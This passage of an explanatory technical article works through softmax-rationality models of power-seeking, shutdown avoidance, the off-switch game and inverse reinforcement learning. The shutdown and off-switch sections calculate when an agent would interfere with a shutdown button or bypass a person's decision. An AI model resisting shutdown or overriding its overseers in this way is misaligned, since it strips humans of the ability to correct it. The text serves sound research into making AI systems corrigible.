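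Counting all reassignments equally doesn't show that developers are likely to produce one that favors power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also point out that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli raise the further problem that training with a reward function needn't produce an agent that tries to maximize that reward in new situations.

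*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems make substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces and fairly specific assumptions about its goals, typically that it maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards. The paper argues that such results are more likely to predict behavior if agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. For a softmax agent, another reason to expect this is that a larger gain in power usually means a larger value gap, and so fewer mistakes at a given temperature.

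Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects more broadly that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a strong enough version of the claim that most goals lead agents to seek power. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs a strong version of that claim. The Pac-Man example shows how far apart the weak and strong versions are, because avoiding a ghost is very different from taking power over people.

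Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the gap between optimal and trained agents. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent has learned one of them. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. This answers the objection that training selects particular goals, but the result still assumes that the agent has a goal and acts on it.

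Turner and Tadepalli instead apply retargetability to the training process itself. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores dangerous rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Go-Explore, which explores much better, could probably learn to seek many different final outcomes. They speculate that more capable training methods are more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. On this view, today's agents may be safe partly because they can't yet carry out long plans. The ten-decision column shows a simple version of this, since an agent that acts too randomly rarely completes a plan that needs ten correct steps.

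Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorems about shutdown, which don't involve counting reward functions, concern an agent with a shutdown button. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under Thornley's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. The paper examines whether this result is enough to show that shutdown is a catastrophically difficult problem.

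How reliably a softmax agent tries to prevent shutdown depends on how much its interference changes the outcome. Suppose staying on is worth 1 more to the agent than shutdown. The button has a 10% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 1% if the agent interferes, and 100% if the agent tries to get it pressed. Interfering is then worth only 0.09 more than leaving the button alone. At T = 0.1, the agent interferes 71% of the time and leaves the button alone 29% of the time. But if it faces the same choice ten times, it will almost certainly interfere at least once.

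### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot's only aim is to benefit a particular person, but it is unsure what is good for them. It can act immediately, which is worth an unknown amount U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

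Let h(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[h(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when U isn't negative, so the robot loses nothing by waiting for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks U could have either sign. If the robot is certain about U, however, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

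Suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting for a rational person's decision is worth 0.9, because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

If the person chooses by softmax, then h(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/T)). The person makes the right decision with probability s = 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), and waiting is worth 0.9s − 0.1(1 − s) = s − 0.1. This is more than 0.8 only if s > 0.9, which requires exp(1/T) > 9. The robot therefore prefers to wait only when T is below 1/ln 9, or about 0.455.

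If the robot thinks its action is good with probability q, at least one half, acting is worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth s + q − 1. Waiting is better exactly when s is above q, so the robot defers only to a person who is more reliable than its own plan:

| Robot's confidence q | Waiting is better while T is below |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 |
| 0.99 | 0.218 |
| 0.9999 | 0.109 |
| limit at one | 0 |

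The order of limits matters. For any fixed q below one, the robot defers if the person's temperature is low enough, but for any fixed positive temperature, it stops deferring once it is confident enough.

A robot can become that confident by learning from the same person. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that an action is good, and the person approves the action. The odds become exp(1/T) to 1, so q equals s and the robot is indifferent between asking again and acting. After a second approval, the odds are exp(2/T) to 1 and the robot prefers to act without asking a third time. This happens at every positive temperature if the person's errors are independent. If the person would repeat the same mistake, the second approval adds little information. A perfectly rational person's first approval would settle the question, and the robot would never have a reason to bypass that person.

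The conclusion also depends on the size of the possible harm. If the robot is 99.9% confident and the possible harm is only 1, it waits only while T is below 0.145. If the possible harm is 100, it waits while T is below about 0.455, because a softmax person almost never allows so large a loss by mistake. Real people may be less reliable when the stakes are high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler shouldn't have an off switch, because a toddler can't tell when something is wrong with the car.

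They also derive the incentive when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[h′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where h′ is the slope of h and C is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides were random, like lightning strikes. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person responds more strongly to the value of the action. For a softmax person, h′ equals h(1 − h)/T. If μ is zero, the robot has no best guess to protect and prefers to wait at every finite temperature.

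Designers could encourage waiting by making the robot less confident, but this lowers the average payoff. In the example with q = 0.9, suppose the person's temperature is 1, so that s is 0.73. A robot programmed to believe that q is 0.6 would wait, and the average payoff would be 0.63 instead of 0.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in simulations that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

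In the original game, only the person makes mistakes. If the robot is a softmax agent too, its incentive to wait may be too weak to have much effect. With a rational person and q = 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.1 more than acting, so a robot with a temperature of 0.1 bypasses the person 27% of the time. With q = 0.99, the advantage falls to 0.01 and the same robot bypasses the person 47.5% of the time. These mistakes reduce the average payoff only slightly if the robot's beliefs are accurate, but an off switch is most useful when those beliefs are wrong.

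Two papers from 2025 extend the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the person sends the robot information about preferences, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate utilities from it. The paper proves that the robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. In the two-outcome example, this is the case where q is one, which s can't exceed. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

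*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command and lets the robot block or cause its own shutdown. The goal is a robot that obeys the command, doesn't interfere to cause or prevent it, and otherwise does its job well. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. In a softmax policy, such a priority would act like an infinite value gap, so the robot would never violate it at any temperature, whereas any finite penalty for ignoring a command would leave some chance of a violation.

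### What choices reveal about rewards

A robot that serves people has to learn what they want, and one source of evidence is what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior. It is easier when the behavior contains mistakes of the right kind. For a single choice, the softmax odds formula can be solved for the value gap:

v(a) − v(b) = T ln(s(a)/s(b)).

If a person chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time and over water 99.3% of the time, tea's utility exceeds coffee's by about 2T and water's by about 5T. An exact maximizer would always choose tea, so we would learn only that tea is best.

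In a longer plan, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what remains unknown. If p is the optimal policy with an entropy bonus and V is the soft value, solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

R(x, a) = T ln p(a|x) + V(x) − γE[V(x′)].

Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, this formula gives a reward function that produces the observed policy and has V as its soft value. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain free. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent prefers an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

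We can separate these motives by observing behavior under the same rewards in two different environments. Suppose an agent at a fork gets an immediate reward and then a final one, both of which depend on the direction it chooses. The difference in value between left and right is the difference in immediate rewards plus γ times the difference in final rewards. At T = 1, an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses left with odds of 4.06 to 1, so the difference in value is 1.4. An agent with the same rewards but γ = 0.5 has odds of 2.72 to 1, so the difference is 1. The final rewards must therefore differ by 1 and the immediate rewards by 0.5. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the whole reward function up to an added constant, if their transitions or discount factors differ in a way that separates the two motives.

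*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares this with the evidence from exact maximizers. A softmax policy determines the reward function except for shifts of reward between earlier and later steps, as a different choice of V produces, and shifts among an action's possible next states that leave the average unchanged. Neither kind of shift affects how policies rank in the original environment. A maximizer's policy is consistent with any reward function that makes the same actions optimal, and those reward functions can rank all other policies differently.

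Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones because choice frequencies reveal the sizes of utility gaps. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, we can't tell whether B is better than an even gamble between A and C. But if a softmax judge with temperature T prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, the utility gaps are about T and 3T. B's utility is then closer to A's than to C's, so B is better than the gamble.

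According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the condition for recovering the reward stays the same if another strongly convex penalty replaces the entropy term, but not if the expert always takes the best action. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the characterization of what remains unknown about the reward to very general state and action spaces. These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives guarantees for finite data, after choosing one of the reward functions that fit equally well.

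### How much data the mistakes require

The observer learns the size of a gap only from mistakes, and these become exponentially rare as the temperature falls. With a gap of g between two actions, the worse one appears once in 1 + exp(g/T) choices on average. After ten mistakes, the estimated gap has a standard error of about a third of T. For a gap of 1:

| T | Probability of the worse action | Choices needed for ten mistakes, on average |
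|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 84 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 1,494 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 220,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 4.9 billion |
| limit at zero | 0 | no number is enough |

In theory, an observer can recover the gap from the policy at any positive temperature, but not in the limit. At T = 0.1, however, an observer learns little more from a thousand observed choices than which action is better. The observer can conclude that the gap is probably above some minimum, but cannot put an upper bound on it.

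Too much noise also makes values hard to estimate, because near-random choices carry little information about them. Estimating a value gap of 1 to within 0.1 takes the fewest choices, about 230, at a temperature of about 0.42. At T = 1, it takes about 510.

### When the observer assumes the wrong temperature

All these calculations assume a known temperature. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that choices identify only the product of the precision and the reward scale.

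An observer who assumes twice the true temperature therefore infers gaps twice as large as the true ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this error leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, and that no other error in the softmax model is guaranteed to do so. If the observer only needs to identify the optimal policies, the model still works for a person who follows any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability.

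The exact-maximizer model is much more fragile, and Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no errors. Suppose a person takes one action 990 times and another 10 times. An observer who believes that the person takes only optimal actions must conclude that the two actions are equally good.

The scale of the rewards matters when someone combines them with a quantity on a fixed scale, such as a KL penalty. Training a language model on rewards twice as large as they should be effectively halves the training temperature, which can make a rare response almost certain, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example.

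The robot's best choice in the off-switch game also depends on the person's temperature. In the example with q = 0.9, suppose the true temperature is 0.6 but the robot assumes 0.3. It waits for the person's decision, which is worth 0.74, although acting would be worth 0.8. If the true temperature is 0.3 and the robot assumes 0.6, it acts without asking, although waiting would be worth 0.87.

A single wrong temperature scales every gap by the same factor, but if the temperature varies, even their ranking can be wrong. Suppose a person compares short answers carefully, at T = 0.5, and long answers hastily, at T = 2. A short answer that is better by 1 wins 88% of the time, while a long answer that is better by 2 wins only 73% of the time. A model with one temperature for both infers that the first gap is twice the second, when it is half. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*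 (2026) therefore lets the precision depend on the context when training a reward model, which gives less weight to judgments that are likely to be distorted. It is difficult to find out how reliable each judgment is without already knowing the right answer.

People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who chooses by softmax over estimated rewards. The paper assumes that the total estimation error grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error goes to zero. The temperature stays fixed because it represents a lasting inability to choose perfectly rather than exploration.

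Errors about how people weigh the future are harder to correct than errors about temperature. Skalse and Abate prove that with a wrong discount factor, the inferred reward function can have different optimal policies from the true one. Suppose a person is equally likely to take 1 now or a prize ten steps later. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the prize must be worth 2.87, but an observer who assumes 0.99 infers only 1.11. A planner using that estimate with the correct discount factor would value the prize at 0.39 today and always take the 1, although the person is indifferent. Rescaling the rewards can't fix this, because only the estimate of the delayed reward is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between reward functions instead of requiring exactly the same optimal policies. It finds that a wide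 class of models still has no guarantee of learning a reward function close to the true one, even when the error in the discount factor is very small.
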